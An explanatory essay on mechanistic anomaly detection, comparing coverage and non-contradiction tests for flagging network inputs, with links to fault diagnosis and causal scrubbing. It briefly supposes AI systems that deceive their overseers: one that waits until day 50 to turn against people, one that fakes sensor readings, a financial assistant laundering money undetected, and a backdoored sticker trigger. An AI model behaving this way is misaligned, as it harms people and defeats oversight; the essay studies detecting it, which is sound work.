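# Coverage versus non-contradiction as the test for flagging anomalous inputs to neural networks

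## What does it mean for a network to give an output for its usual reason?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed safety check for neural networks. It flags an input when the network produces its output through a different internal computation than usual, even if the output looks normal. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs score well on examples, usually as measured by a loss, which is low when the output is good. Because no programmer wrote the resulting computation, developers mostly cannot say how it works, and they judge the network by its outputs. But two outputs can look alike and have the same low loss even though very different computations produced them, and a developer may have good reason to trust only one of those computations.

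The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does mainly theoretical work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, a problem known as AI alignment. ARC first worked on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which means getting a model to report facts that it has in some sense worked out but that its users cannot check. According to ARC's 2024 overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, it next tried to define what counts as an explanation of a computation, and in late 2022 it proposed mechanistic anomaly detection as a use for such explanations. Paul Christiano set out the proposal in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal account of joint work with his colleague Mark Xu.

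### The diamond in the vault

In Christiano's example, a vault holds a diamond, cameras monitor the vault, and a machine-learning model is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use the model to find out whether the diamond will be safe. But the model predicts camera images, and an image can show a diamond because the real one is still in the vault, because someone has tampered with the cameras, or because someone has replaced the diamond with a fake. The model may predict the image correctly in each case, so the owner cannot tell from its output which case applies.

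Adding sensors does not remove the difficulty in principle. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Xu explained that the diamond stands for people who are alive and well. He described an extreme case in which an AI system has killed everyone and hacked the cameras and heartbeat monitors so that they keep showing healthy people. A lone survivor locked in a box could not tell that anything was wrong, even with access to every sensor ever made.

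The computation inside the model may differ between the cases. The Alignment Research Center post therefore starts from a reference set, a trusted collection of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does stay there. On this set, the model's predictions follow a very specific pattern: millions of pixels combine into the image of a diamond, views from different cameras are consistent, and the object keeps its position and shape over time. Christiano wants a mechanistic explanation of this pattern, an account of why this particular computation, run on these inputs, produces it. He sets aside what he calls the teleological explanation, that training pushed the model to match reality and real diamonds stay where they are, because the weights alone determine what the model does, whatever their history.

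The usual explanation, which Christiano writes as π, is an account in terms of the network's internals of why it behaves as it does on the reference set. Its content depends on the model. A very simple predictor might treat objects, including the diamond, as basic items that persist by assumption. A more complex predictor might contain something like a simulation of physics, in which the diamond's persistence follows from photons reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

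Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture does not change. Before the swap, it stayed the same because the atoms in front of the camera stayed the same. Now it stays the same because the robber studied the diamond's appearance and made an object that reflects light in nearly the same way. If the robber instead tampers with the cameras, the usual explanation fails at a different step, because the cameras no longer capture light from the vault. The proposal relies on these differences leaving a trace in the model's computation. Xu told Filan explicitly that the mechanisms that matter are those in the AI's own processing of the situation.

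### Odd inputs and odd handling

Ordinary anomaly detection works on measurements. Xu gives the example of a factory whose managers cannot define a bad widget but know that the average widget is good. They measure every widget and refuse to sell any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. The same method would flag any network input that looks unlike the reference set.

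A mechanistic detector examines how the network processes the input. The Alignment Research Center post defines the problem in terms of a function f that combines a model with some property of its output, such as whether the model predicts that the diamond will look safe. On the reference data D, the value of f varies around its mean E[f]. Given a new input x*, the task is to determine how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones.

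A network can process an unusual input in its usual way. For example, a network that has learned to add may run the same algorithm on two numbers larger than any in its training data, and Xu would not count that as an anomaly. He made the same point about an AI journalist that covers a kind of event absent from its training, a coup attempt whose leader calls it off after a day. The mechanism stays the same if the system describes what its cameras show and files the story as it always has, but changes if it starts inventing the story.

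An ordinary input can also produce an output for an unusual reason, as one of Christiano's suggested toy experiments shows. A program turns strings of 10,000 bits into images by reading the bits as instructions to draw lines, circles, squares and single pixels. A neural network learns to detect a square near the center. It nearly always fires because the bits called for a square there. Occasionally, if the images are noisy enough, it fires because four unrelated lines happen to fall in roughly the right places. The string of bits behind such an image came from the same source as the others and is not unusual, so a filter on inputs would let it through. The same filter might well block the harmless addition of large numbers.

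The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* (2024) defines a "mechanistic anomaly", and the same definition appears in the paper it summarizes, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. Let M be a network that has learned to achieve a low average loss on a distribution D of inputs, and let x* be a new input, perhaps quite unlike those in D. Then x* is a mechanistic anomaly if M's loss on it is also low, but for a "different reason" from the one that keeps the average loss on D low.

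Requiring a low loss limits the definition to cases that need a special detector, since a high loss already reveals the problem. ARC's example is a financial assistant that buys stocks and moves money between accounts. Its loss is low on D because it makes sound financial decisions, but low on x* because it runs a money-laundering scheme that the loss function doesn't detect. The example works only if the assistant was not also laundering money on D. If it had been doing so unnoticed, laundering would be among the usual reasons, so the reference set has to consist of behavior that people have grounds to trust. The definition also doesn't mention harm, so an honest investment strategy of a wholly new kind could satisfy it too.

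The phrase "different reason" is hard to define, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) itself leaves it in quotation marks. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher reports that nobody has managed to turn the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He adds that ARC has mostly set the topic aside while it works on the prior question of why models get a low loss. Any attempt to sharpen the definition also has to start there, by working out what an explanation is.

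### Explanations that fall short of proof

A proof would be the most rigorous kind of explanation, but Christiano does not expect to prove even that a diamond present at one moment will probably be present at the next in a model that resembles a physical simulation. ARC instead uses heuristic explanations, also called heuristic arguments. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess about a computation, assumes no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and can be revised.

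Mathematicians have long reasoned this way. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses the example of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The problem is to estimate how many such pairs lie below a large number N. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is very hard to calculate, but someone who knows of no connection between the two events can treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities. This gives 1/(ln N)² for each x, and so about N/(ln N)² pairs below N. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the method predicts about one pair.

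Further arguments can change the estimate. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, and odd numbers are twice as likely to be prime as numbers in general. This and the other known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 percent. An argument can also overturn an estimate completely. The same multiplication gives about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

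A proof verifier takes a statement and a purported proof and returns "true", "false" or no verdict, and it can reach a verdict only if the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and always returns a number, which is a default estimate if no argument bears on the quantity. Unlike a valid proof, which settles a question for good, any heuristic argument may be overridden by another, so the estimator must be able to combine several. A heuristic argument also has to deal only with the correlations that somebody has noticed, whereas a proof has to exclude every correlation that could invalidate the result. This makes heuristic arguments much easier to find, and it is why ARC hopes that short ones exist for large networks whose behavior has no short proof. People also don't need to be able to understand these arguments, unlike the explanations sought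 in most work on interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts represent.

Christiano and colleagues also distinguish heuristic arguments from experiments. Counting the twin primes up to a million would suggest an answer for larger numbers, but it would not explain why that answer should hold. Anomaly detection depends on the explanation, because many different internal mechanisms could produce the same low error rate on a thousand test inputs.

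In the 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues write the estimator as G, for "guesser". G(Y | Π) is its best guess at the quantity Y, given the set of arguments Π. They illustrate how G should behave with a sum that anyone could compute but few people know offhand. In this example, Y is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in √101, √102, and so on up to √120.

With no arguments, each digit might be anything from 0 to 9, for an average of 4.5. The default estimate is

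G(Y | ∅) = 20 × 4.5 = 90.

Now give G an argument π₁₀₁, which shows that 101 lies between the squares of 10.049875 and 10.049876. The sixth digit of √101 is therefore 5. G should replace one of its guesses and leave the other nineteen alone:

G(Y | π₁₀₁) = 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5.

A second argument shows that the sixth digit of √102 is 4, and the estimate returns to 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90. Once G has all twenty arguments, it has the exact sum, 78. The first argument was correct but moved the estimate away from 78. Christiano and colleagues warned in 2022 that a valid argument can by chance make a guess worse, and that someone who picks arguments to mislead will usually succeed.

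G uses only the arguments in Π, so its estimate is what an observer would guess after doing those calculations and no others. ARC wants to exploit this limitation by letting Y be a network's loss and Π the arguments that explain why the loss is low on the reference set. G is still hypothetical, and Christiano and colleagues (2024) leave open how to build an estimator that merges arguments in a reasonable way.

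### Two ways for an explanation to stop applying

Christiano's strategy for the vault is to first find the normal reason π that the diamond appears in untampered images, and then, in the words of the Alignment Research Center post, to "test whether the explanation π still applies or if something different is happening." An explanation can fail to apply in two senses, and the post includes both.

In one sense, the usual explanation fails when one of its claims is false. Christiano treats the fake diamond this way. The usual explanation included the claim that the light came from an approximately stable arrangement of atoms, and during the theft the arrangement was not stable. Xu gave Filan a similar account of an AI system that checks the date every day and plans to turn against people from day 50. If training covers only the first 40 days, any explanation of the system's good behavior in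 training has to include the claim that the check always finds a date before day 50, which is false on day 50. A detector can flag the input for this reason alone, even if nobody can tell what the system is about to do. This reading leads to a non-contradiction test.

In the other sense, an explanation fails when it does not account for the output. Christiano's abstract statement of the problem fits this sense because it concerns how much of a deviation the normal reasons capture. Another proposal from Xu's interview also fits: look for a heuristic argument that explains 99.9 percent of the variance in the model's behavior during training but does not explain the new data point. If such an argument exists, the new output came from a part of the model that was responsible for only a thousandth of the variance during training. This can happen even if everything in the argument is true. This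 reading leads to a coverage test.

A plain swap or a hacked camera fails in both senses, which may be why the post never separates the two. Another of its cases is less clear. Christiano imagines a robber who leaves a perfect replica, correct down to the position of each atom, and says the usual explanation still does not apply. Atoms normally stay in place because the forces between them resist small fluctuations, but here a giant disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged. If the usual explanation includes the claim that only small fluctuations occur, the theft makes that claim false. If it includes only the claim that the atoms withstand small fluctuations, that claim stays true during the theft, and the explanation just doesn't account for why the replica matches.

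## What are the two tests, and on which inputs do they disagree?

Christiano's perfect replica example shows why a detector needs a fixed meaning for "the explanation still applies". The detector may miss the theft under one meaning but will catch it under the other. Both meanings can be stated precisely in logic.

Let E be the claims that make up the usual explanation, I the facts about an input and how the network processed it, and O the statement that the network gave the output it did. Statements are consistent if they could all be true together, and they entail another statement if it must be true whenever they all are.

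The non-contradiction test flags an input only if E, I and O are inconsistent. The coverage test flags an input unless E and I are consistent and together entail O. Neither name comes from ARC.

The coverage test needs its consistency condition because contradictory statements entail everything. When Xu's date-checking AI system reaches day 50, the facts contradict the usual explanation. Together they entail any output, including a disastrous one, so the input would pass without the condition. The facts in I also must not determine the output by themselves. If I included every number inside the network, someone could recompute the output exactly from I alone. Every input that did not contradict the explanation would then pass, even if the explanation was irrelevant to the output.

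An input that passes the coverage test also passes the non-contradiction test, because consistent statements cannot contradict something they entail. The tests therefore disagree only on uncovered inputs, those whose output the usual explanation neither accounts for nor contradicts. The coverage test flags these inputs, and the non-contradiction test does not.

### Whiskers and cats

Suppose a network sorts pictures into 100 classes and has an internal quantity, the whisker feature, that is high when a picture shows whiskers. The usual explanation of its "cat" labels is the single claim that if the whisker feature exceeds 0.5, the output is "cat". A pair such as (0.9, cat) gives the feature's value and the output.

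Both tests pass (0.9, cat), because the claim applies and entails the output. Both flag (0.9, dog), because the claim is false there.

The tests disagree on (0.1, cat). The non-contradiction test passes it because an "if" statement with an unmet condition is true whatever follows, so the claim is still true and nothing conflicts with the output. The coverage test flags it because the explanation doesn't make "cat" any more likely than the other 99 labels. The picture might show a cat from behind, which the network recognized by its tail, or a truck with a small sticker that someone had secretly trained the network to label "cat". Neither test can tell these two pictures apart, because the explanation doesn't cover tails or stickers.

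The coverage test as defined so far wrongly flags the input (0.1, dog), because the explanation does not entail "dog". It would also flag every correctly labeled truck and teapot, even though the whisker claim is not meant to explain those labels. The fix is to require coverage only of the behavior the explanation is meant to explain, here the output "cat", and to require only that other outputs not contradict the explanation. The revised test passes (0.1, dog) but still flags (0.9, dog), which contradicts the claim.

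ARC's proposal includes a similar restriction, since its detector examines new inputs on which the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe.

Neither test can detect anomalies in steps earlier than those the explanation covers. For example, a picture of a dog with whiskers painted on its face could produce (0.9, cat), which would pass both tests. The tests could catch it only if the explanation also described how the pixels normally raise the whisker feature.

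### Replacing certainty with probability

Few claims about a large network hold without exception. Suppose that when a whisker feature is above 0.5, the network labels 98 percent of the pictures in the reference set "cat". The claim then becomes P(cat | feature above 0.5) = 0.98. When the feature is 0.5 or lower, the explanation gives no probability, and the detector uses a default of 1/100 for each label.

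The surprise of a single output is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, measured in bits, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. A "cat" label that the explanation covers has a surprise of −log₂ 0.98, or about 0.03 bits, and a "cat" label that it does not cover has a surprise of −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits. If the remaining 2 percent in the covered case is spread evenly over the other 99 labels, a "dog" label with a high whisker feature has a probability of about 1 in 4,950 and a surprise of 12.3 bits.

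| Feature and output | Surprise in bits | Non-contradiction test | Coverage test on all outputs | Coverage test on "cat" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, cat) | 0.03 | pass | pass | pass |
| (0.9, dog) | 12.3 | flag | flag | flag |
| (0.1, cat) | 6.6 | pass | flag | flag |
| (0.1, dog) | 6.6 | pass | flag | pass |

In this form, the coverage test flags an output whose surprise exceeds a threshold, and any threshold between 0.03 and 6.6 bits separates the two "cat" cases. A neater way to handle (0.1, dog) is to score only whether the label is "cat" or something else. The default probability of "something else" is 99/100, so the surprise falls to about 0.01 bits.

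The non-contradiction test flags an input when a stated claim fails, but it is less clear when a probabilistic claim fails. A single picture of a dog cannot refute the claim that 98 percent of high-whisker pictures get the label "cat", because the claim allows two exceptions in every hundred. The detector therefore needs a rule for when such a claim fails. It could count the claim as failed whenever the whisker feature exceeds 0.5 and the label is not "cat", but then it would flag 2 percent of the high-whisker pictures in the reference set itself.

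A claim in the explanation makes (0.9, dog) improbable. (0.1, cat) is also improbable, but only because no claim in the explanation applies to it and the default probability is low. The non-contradiction test depends on this difference, which a low surprise threshold does not take into account.

The size of the default therefore matters a lot. If the network had only two labels, an uncovered "cat" would carry just one bit of surprise, too little to raise much suspicion. Coverage is more demanding when the behavior would be very unlikely without an explanation. The diamond is such a case, since millions of pixels would almost never form a consistent image of one by chance.

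### The same choice in fault diagnosis

Artificial intelligence researchers faced this choice in the 1980s, when they wanted programs to find faults in devices by reasoning from a description of how the device works. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, built his definition on consistency. The description SD of a system states how each component c behaves if it is not abnormal, written ¬AB(c). OBS is what someone has observed. A diagnosis is a minimal set Δ of components for which

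SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c not in Δ}

is consistent. Put simply, it names just enough broken parts to remove the conflict between the description and the observation.

Reiter's example is a full adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should return a sum digit of 0 and a carry digit of 1, but the circuit in the example returns 1 and 0. In one diagnosis, the only broken gate is one that feeds both outputs. In each of two others, a pair of gates is broken. All three diagnoses are consistent with the wrong digits, because a broken gate could produce any output. None of them implies those digits, because the circuit's description doesn't specify what a broken gate does.

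The alternative is abductive diagnosis, which explains an observation by finding a minimal set of assumptions that, together with the background knowledge, implies it. Poole's *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis* compares the two approaches using a battery that normally gives between 1.2 and 1.6 volts. Two such batteries in series should give at least 2.4 volts, but the meter reads 1.456. For a consistency-based diagnosis, it is enough to assume that one battery is abnormal. An abductive diagnosis also needs a description of how abnormal batteries behave, and even "this battery is flat" is too vague, since a flat battery might give anything from 0.3 to 1.2 volts. Poole therefore has the hypothesis state both that the battery is flat and what voltage it produces.

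The approaches differ most on an observation that nobody anticipated. Abduction yields no diagnosis, because no available assumption implies the observation. A consistency-based diagnosis does not change, because the observation conflicts with nothing. According to Poole, consistency-based methods are therefore "unable to detect when the system's knowledge is inadequate to explain a particular observation." An uncovered input to a neural network is such an observation.

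None of this work concerned neural networks. A diagnostic program searches for the set of faults that best fits what went wrong, whereas an anomaly detector starts from a single fixed assumption that everything is working as usual and checks a new case against it. The non-contradiction test therefore corresponds to checking whether Reiter's definition allows the empty diagnosis, in which no components are faulty. The coverage test corresponds to checking whether normal operation implies the output.

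Another of Poole's examples shows why either test needs facts from inside the device. An inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Two working inverters in series return a 1 when given a 1, but so do two broken ones that each pass their input through unchanged. The output is consistent with normal working and implied by it, so neither test would flag the broken pair from the input and output alone. Measuring the wire between the inverters would distinguish the two cases. Reiter treats such a measurement as one more observation, and a network's internal values can be used in the same way.

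### Vague predictions and partial demands

Theseider Dupré's *Abductive and Consistency-Based Diagnosis Revisited* restates both definitions in terms of sets, which makes it easy to see where they differ. A model predicts that a quantity will take some value in a set S, and an observation places it in a set O. The prediction is consistent with the observation if S and O overlap, and implies the observation if S lies entirely inside O. If the model makes no prediction, S is the whole range of possible values.

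For the cat network, a whisker feature of 0.9 gives S = {cat}. A feature of 0.1 gives an S that contains all 100 labels, which overlaps with {cat} but does not lie inside it. Theseider Dupré proves that the two definitions coincide if a model always predicts exactly one value. So the two tests would always agree if the explanation fixed the output on every input. They disagree when the explanation is vague or does not apply to the input.

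Strict entailment can be too much to require when a model is vague. In one of Theseider Dupré's examples, a faulty pump reduces the flow into a tank, and a control system responds by reducing the flow out. A model that records only whether each flow is above or below normal cannot predict how the liquid level will change. The pump fault is therefore consistent with every later trend in the level but implies none of them, even when it is the true cause. He adds an assumption about which change is larger, which lets the model predict the trend. For a network, another option is to use probabilities instead of strict entailment. An explanation that narrows 100 labels to "cat" or "lynx" does not entail "cat", but if the two are equally likely, it reduces the surprise of "cat" from 6.6 bits to 1.

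A detector can also require coverage for some outputs and only consistency for others. *A spectrum of logical definitions of model-based diagnosis* (Console and Torasso, 1991) combines consistency-based and abductive diagnosis in a single framework that captures most of the definitions then in the literature. In Theseider Dupré's restatement, the person who sets up the problem chooses which observations the diagnosis has to imply, and it only has to be consistent with the rest. Choosing no observations gives consistency-based diagnosis, and choosing all of them gives abductive diagnosis. Requiring coverage for "cat" labels but only consistency for the other 99 labels falls between the two.

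Console and Torasso relate how strictly a diagnosis should be defined to how complete the model is. Requiring a diagnosis to imply an observation is reasonable if the model includes every way the observation could come about, but will rule out true diagnoses if the model leaves some out. For a network, this suggests requiring coverage where the explanation is believed to list all the legitimate routes to an output.

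The framework exempts a system's inputs from explanation. Poole gives the example of a device that receives a 4 and produces a 16. Someone supplied the 4, so a diagnosis should explain only why the device produced a 16 given a 4. Similarly, a coverage test does not require an explanation of why someone showed the network a particular picture, so it can pass a very unusual picture that the network handles in its usual way.

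### Turning a missing explanation into a contradiction

The two tests agree about the cats if we add to the explanation the claim that the output is "cat" only if the whisker feature exceeds 0.5. Then (0.1, cat) contradicts the explanation, and (0.1, dog) is still consistent with it. The non-contradiction test now gives the same result on all four inputs as the coverage test restricted to "cat".

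Logicians call such a claim a completion or closure axiom. If c₁, …, cₙ are all the known causes of an effect o, the axiom has the form

o → c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ,

which means that whenever o occurs, at least one of the causes is present. Reiter used axioms of this form to express a model of medical diagnosis that James Reggia and colleagues had developed. Each observed symptom implies that the patient has at least one of the diseases that can cause it, and the program assumes that each disease is absent unless the symptoms force it to conclude otherwise. Reiter proved that the consistency-based diagnoses are then exactly the minimal covers, meaning sets of diseases that account for every symptom and from which no disease can be dropped.

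Kurt Konolige proved a more general result in a paper in *Working Notes of the 1990 Spring Symposium on Automated Abduction* (O'Rorke, ed., 1990). He takes any theory of causes and effects in first-order logic, adds an axiom of this kind for each possible observation, and assumes that as few causes as possible are present. Every abductive explanation in the original theory then follows from the enlarged one. *On the relationship between abduction and deduction* (1991) likewise proves that, for a broad class of theories, abductive explanations are what ordinary deduction yields from the completed theory.

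Poole proved in *Representing Diagnosis Knowledge* that the two kinds of diagnosis match exactly under several conditions. The domain must consist of statements that are either true or false, and no chain of causes may lead back to its start. The listed causes of each symptom must be exhaustive, and the most basic causes must have no causes of their own. Any other constraint that implies a symptom must also imply one of its listed causes. Under these conditions, a consistency-based program with the completion axioms and an abductive program without them find the same basic causes. The correspondence is clearest for a symptom with no listed cause. The abductive program cannot explain the symptom, and the consistency-based program reaches a contradiction when it is observed, because its completion axiom amounts to the claim that it never occurs.

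Most of these conditions are easy to meet for the cat network. The threshold of 0.5 turns the feature into a statement that is true or false, and information moves through the network in only one direction, so there are no causal loops. The hard condition is that the list of causes be exhaustive. If the reference set includes cats seen from behind, and the network labels them correctly by their tails, then "cat only if the whisker feature exceeds 0.5" is false of that set. If the set includes no such cats, the claim is true of the set but may be false of a cat seen from behind that is outside it.

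The diagnosis literature treats this as the main drawback of completion. In the 1990 paper, Konolige warns that the consistency-based approach will force incorrect conclusions when we lack reliable knowledge of all the causes. Konolige (1992), in *Abduction Vs. Closure In Causal Theories*, calls completion strictly stronger than abduction but notes that it requires full knowledge of causation in the domain. The completed explanation in the example is stronger because it implies, from a low whisker feature alone, that the label will not be "cat", whereas the original implies nothing about the label.

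In his paper on normality and faults, Poole remarks that the assumption of complete knowledge is usually false, and he shows that it is also awkward to revise. Suppose we discover that undersized batteries, which give between 0.5 and 0.8 volts, sometimes end up in the circuit. The abductive program needs one new hypothesis and one new fact, but the consistency-based program already contains statements that rule such batteries out, so the programmer has to find and rewrite each of them. The same would happen if we discovered the tail route. We would add a second "if" claim to an ordinary explanation, but in a completed one we would also have to replace "only if whiskers" with "only if whiskers or tail".

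Poole also makes any list of causes exhaustive by adding one called "occurred for another reason". The axiom for the network would then be that the label is "cat" only if the whisker feature exceeds 0.5 or there is another reason, which is true by construction. If the usual explanation includes the assumption that no other reason is at work, (0.1, cat) contradicts it and the detector flags the input. If the explanation instead lets the detector freely assume "another reason", it covers any cat label, so the coverage test can never flag one.

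A completion axiom can also be probabilistic. Suppose only one in a thousand reference-set pictures with a low whisker feature gets the label "cat", and the explanation includes this claim. The surprise of (0.1, cat) then rises from 6.6 bits to about 10, and it comes from a stated claim instead of a default. A detector can count the input as a failure of that claim, but it will also flag the one in a thousand low-whisker pictures on which the network was behaving as usual.

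### Who carries the burden of proof

Without completion, the choice of test determines what a detector does when it has too little information. The non-contradiction test treats an input as normal until something in the explanation turns out false, while the coverage test treats an instance of the behavior as suspect until the explanation accounts for it. Reiter's theory shares the non-contradiction test's presumption of normality. If an observation fits the assumption that all components work, the only diagnosis is the empty one, and Reiter comments that "we observe nothing wrong, so there is no reason to conjecture a faulty component."

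Because of this difference, the two tests respond differently when claims are added to the explanation. In the logical version, a new claim can create contradictions but cannot remove them, so it can only add flags under the non-contradiction test. Under the coverage test, a new claim can help to entail more outputs, so it removes flags, except on inputs that it contradicts. Suppose that researchers add the claim that the output is "cat" if a tail feature exceeds 0.5. The coverage test stops flagging cats seen from behind. The non-contradiction test already passed those cats, but it now flags any picture that the network labels "dog" when the tail feature exceeds 0.5.

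An unfinished explanation therefore tends to make the non-contradiction test too lenient and the coverage test too strict. If the explanation makes no claims at all, the non-contradiction test passes everything and the coverage test flags every instance of the behavior. This pattern is less reliable for heuristic explanations, because a new argument can move a probability in either direction, as the digit of √101 moved the estimate of the sum away from its true value.

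In the procedure sketched in the appendix to the Alignment Research Center post, the detector looks for a set of reasons that accounts for nearly all of the trusted behavior but not for the new case. If such a set exists, the detector conservatively assumes that the diamond appears safe for an abnormal reason. Christiano intends the procedure for choosing among plans to protect the diamond, where the owner can reject a suspect plan and look for another.

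## How can an explanation pass a test without explaining anything?

Both tests assume that a person or a search procedure has already produced the usual explanation. If that explanation only has to pass the test on the reference set, either test is easy to pass without explaining anything. A vacuous explanation passes the non-contradiction test because it implies so little that almost no input can contradict it. A catch-all explanation passes the coverage test because it is permissive enough to account for any output, good or bad.

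### Deleting claims

Under the non-contradiction test, deleting claims from an explanation can remove flags but never add them. If a shortened explanation E′ contradicts the facts about some input, so does the original E, because E contains every claim in E′. If we delete every claim, only the facts about the input and the network's real output remain. These facts are consistent because they all describe something that actually happened, so the empty explanation passes the test on every input.

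Under the coverage test, deleting premises from E to get E′ can only add flags among the inputs that E does not contradict. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion, so if E doesn't entail an output, E′ doesn't either.

When an input contradicts the explanation E, deleting the false claim can remove the flag. Suppose the explanation of the cat network includes the claims that a high whisker feature means "cat" and that a high stripe feature means "tiger". A striped tabby labeled "cat" contradicts the second claim. If we delete that claim, the whisker claim still covers the tabby, and the picture passes both tests.

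With revisable estimates, deleting a true claim can also clear a flag. Suppose, as before, that 98 percent of pictures with a high whisker feature get the label "cat", but only 30 percent do when a muzzle feature is also high, because most of those pictures show dogs. For a cat with an unusually long face, adding the second claim raises the surprise of the label from 0.03 bits to about 1.7. A detector with a threshold of 1 bit would then flag a picture it had passed, although the second claim is true. Someone who wanted the picture to pass could leave that claim out.

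### The lamp that shines without power

Researchers in fault diagnosis met a similar problem in the 1980s. Struss and Dressler's *Physical Negation* (1989) describes a power supply that feeds several lamps in parallel. Two lamps are dark and a third is shining. The obvious diagnosis is that the two dark lamps are broken. Reiter's consistency-based definition also allows a second diagnosis, in which the supply is dead and the shining lamp is broken. Under this diagnosis the dark lamps work, since a good lamp stays dark without power, and the third lamp must be abnormal because it shines without power.

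This diagnosis is absurd but consistent, because the circuit's description, like that of Reiter's adder, does not specify what a broken part does. An abductive program would reject the diagnosis, because a dead supply and a broken lamp do not together imply that the lamp shines. But it would also reject the sensible diagnosis until someone added a rule that broken lamps stay dark.

Such information about how a component behaves when it is broken is called a fault model. A fault model for a burnt-out lamp is not enough, because the lamp might be broken in a way nobody has listed. Struss and Dressler therefore add a rule they call physical negation, under which a component is working if the observations rule out all its known faults. The shining lamp cannot be burnt out, so it works. A working lamp shines only with power, so the supply works too, and the two dark lamps must be broken.

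Like a completion axiom, the rule has the weakness of assuming that the list of faults is complete. The more modest claim that no lamp shines without power would also work here. Both remedies add a statement about what does not happen, and a new input can contradict the usual explanation of a network only if that explanation includes such statements.

### A hypothesis that forbids every swap

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a way to test explanations of neural networks by experiment. Redwood did not design the method to flag anomalous inputs, but the Alignment Research Center post mentions it as another notion of explanation that might serve for anomaly detection.

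A hypothesis in causal scrubbing consists of a diagram of the network's computation, a simpler diagram that interprets it, and a map from parts of the simpler diagram to parts of the network's diagram. In one of Redwood's examples, each input contains three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A computes whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D computes whether at least one of those two numbers is above 3. Under this hypothesis, the third number and part C don't matter.

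If this is right, certain activations (the numbers that the network's parts produce on a given input) should be interchangeable. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number above 3, so A's activation on one should be able to replace its activation on the other without harm. C's activation can come from any input at all. The algorithm starts at the output and works back toward the input, and at each step it picks at random from all the replacements that the hypothesis allows. It then measures the loss of this "scrubbed" network. The score is

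(L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original),

where L_original is the normal loss and L_shuffled is the loss after someone has randomly reassigned the correct answers. A hypothesis scores 100 percent if the swaps leave the average loss unchanged.

Redwood tried this on a small network that decides whether the parentheses in a string are balanced. A broad claim about which parts of the network carry the important information scored 88 or 84 percent when combined with one of two more detailed claims, and 72 percent when combined with both. More specific hypotheses allow more swaps, and each swap can hurt the network's performance. In a second experiment, on how a small language model continues repeated sequences, the first hypothesis scored 35 percent. The researchers raised this to 86 percent, mainly by letting information flow along additional paths, which reduced the number of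 swaps the hypothesis allowed.

In the extreme case, the interpretation has one node for every part of the network, and every node keeps a copy of the whole input. The algorithm may replace an activation only with one from an input that gives that node the same value. If no two inputs in the dataset are identical, the only such input is the original one. The algorithm therefore replaces every activation with itself, the loss does not change, and the score is 100 percent.

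Redwood Research compares a hypothesis to a blacklist of interventions, and the hypothesis that "everything matters" blacklists all of them. A comment under the post describes it as the null hypothesis, the state of knowing nothing about a model. The method therefore scores knowing nothing 28 points better than the detailed account of the parentheses network. One of the method's developers later gave several reasons why few people had built on it, including that it "makes your explanations look bad".

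The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* represents ignorance in a different way. Someone with no idea how a network works could propose that its inputs and outputs are unrelated. The algorithm can then mix up everything, and the score is zero. The difference arises because, under the rules, leaving a part of the network out of the diagram counts as claiming that the part is unimportant, so proposing an empty diagram is the boldest claim possible.

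Causal scrubbing therefore resembles either test, depending on what we count as a claim. It works like a coverage test if we count the contents of the diagram, because an empty diagram scores nothing and the score generally rises as someone fills in how the output is produced. If we count the permitted swaps instead, it works like a non-contradiction test, since a hypothesis that permits no swaps cannot fail.

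### Remedies for vagueness

Redwood's researchers knew that false hypotheses could score well. One cause is that scrubbing can accidentally improve a network. Suppose the network's output contains a random error, and the loss is the average of that error squared. We can write the error as the sum of two equal halves. If the hypothesis treats the halves as unrelated, the algorithm takes them from different inputs, so they partly cancel and the scrubbed network has half the loss of the real one. Adding the true claim that the halves always match brings the estimated performance back down, which is another case where an extra claim makes an explanation look worse.

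To deal with such cases, the appendix proposes letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis. If the additions change the estimated performance considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. The combined hypothesis allows a swap only if both the original and the adversary's hypothesis allow it. This would catch the mismatched halves, but it cannot expose a hypothesis that forbids every swap. Whatever the adversary adds, the combined hypothesis still forbids every swap, so the score stays at 100 percent.

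The researchers leave open how to reward specific explanations. They tentatively suggest limiting how much a hypothesis may reduce the entropy, or randomness, of the sampled inputs, but the scoring rule itself includes no such limit. For example, take a dataset of 1,024 equally likely inputs and a network with three paths from input to output. If each path may use its own random input, the choice involves 3 × 10 = 30 bits of randomness. If the hypothesis forbids every swap, all three paths must use the same input, and only 10 bits remain, a reduction of 20 bits. Any limit below 20 bits would exclude this hypothesis.

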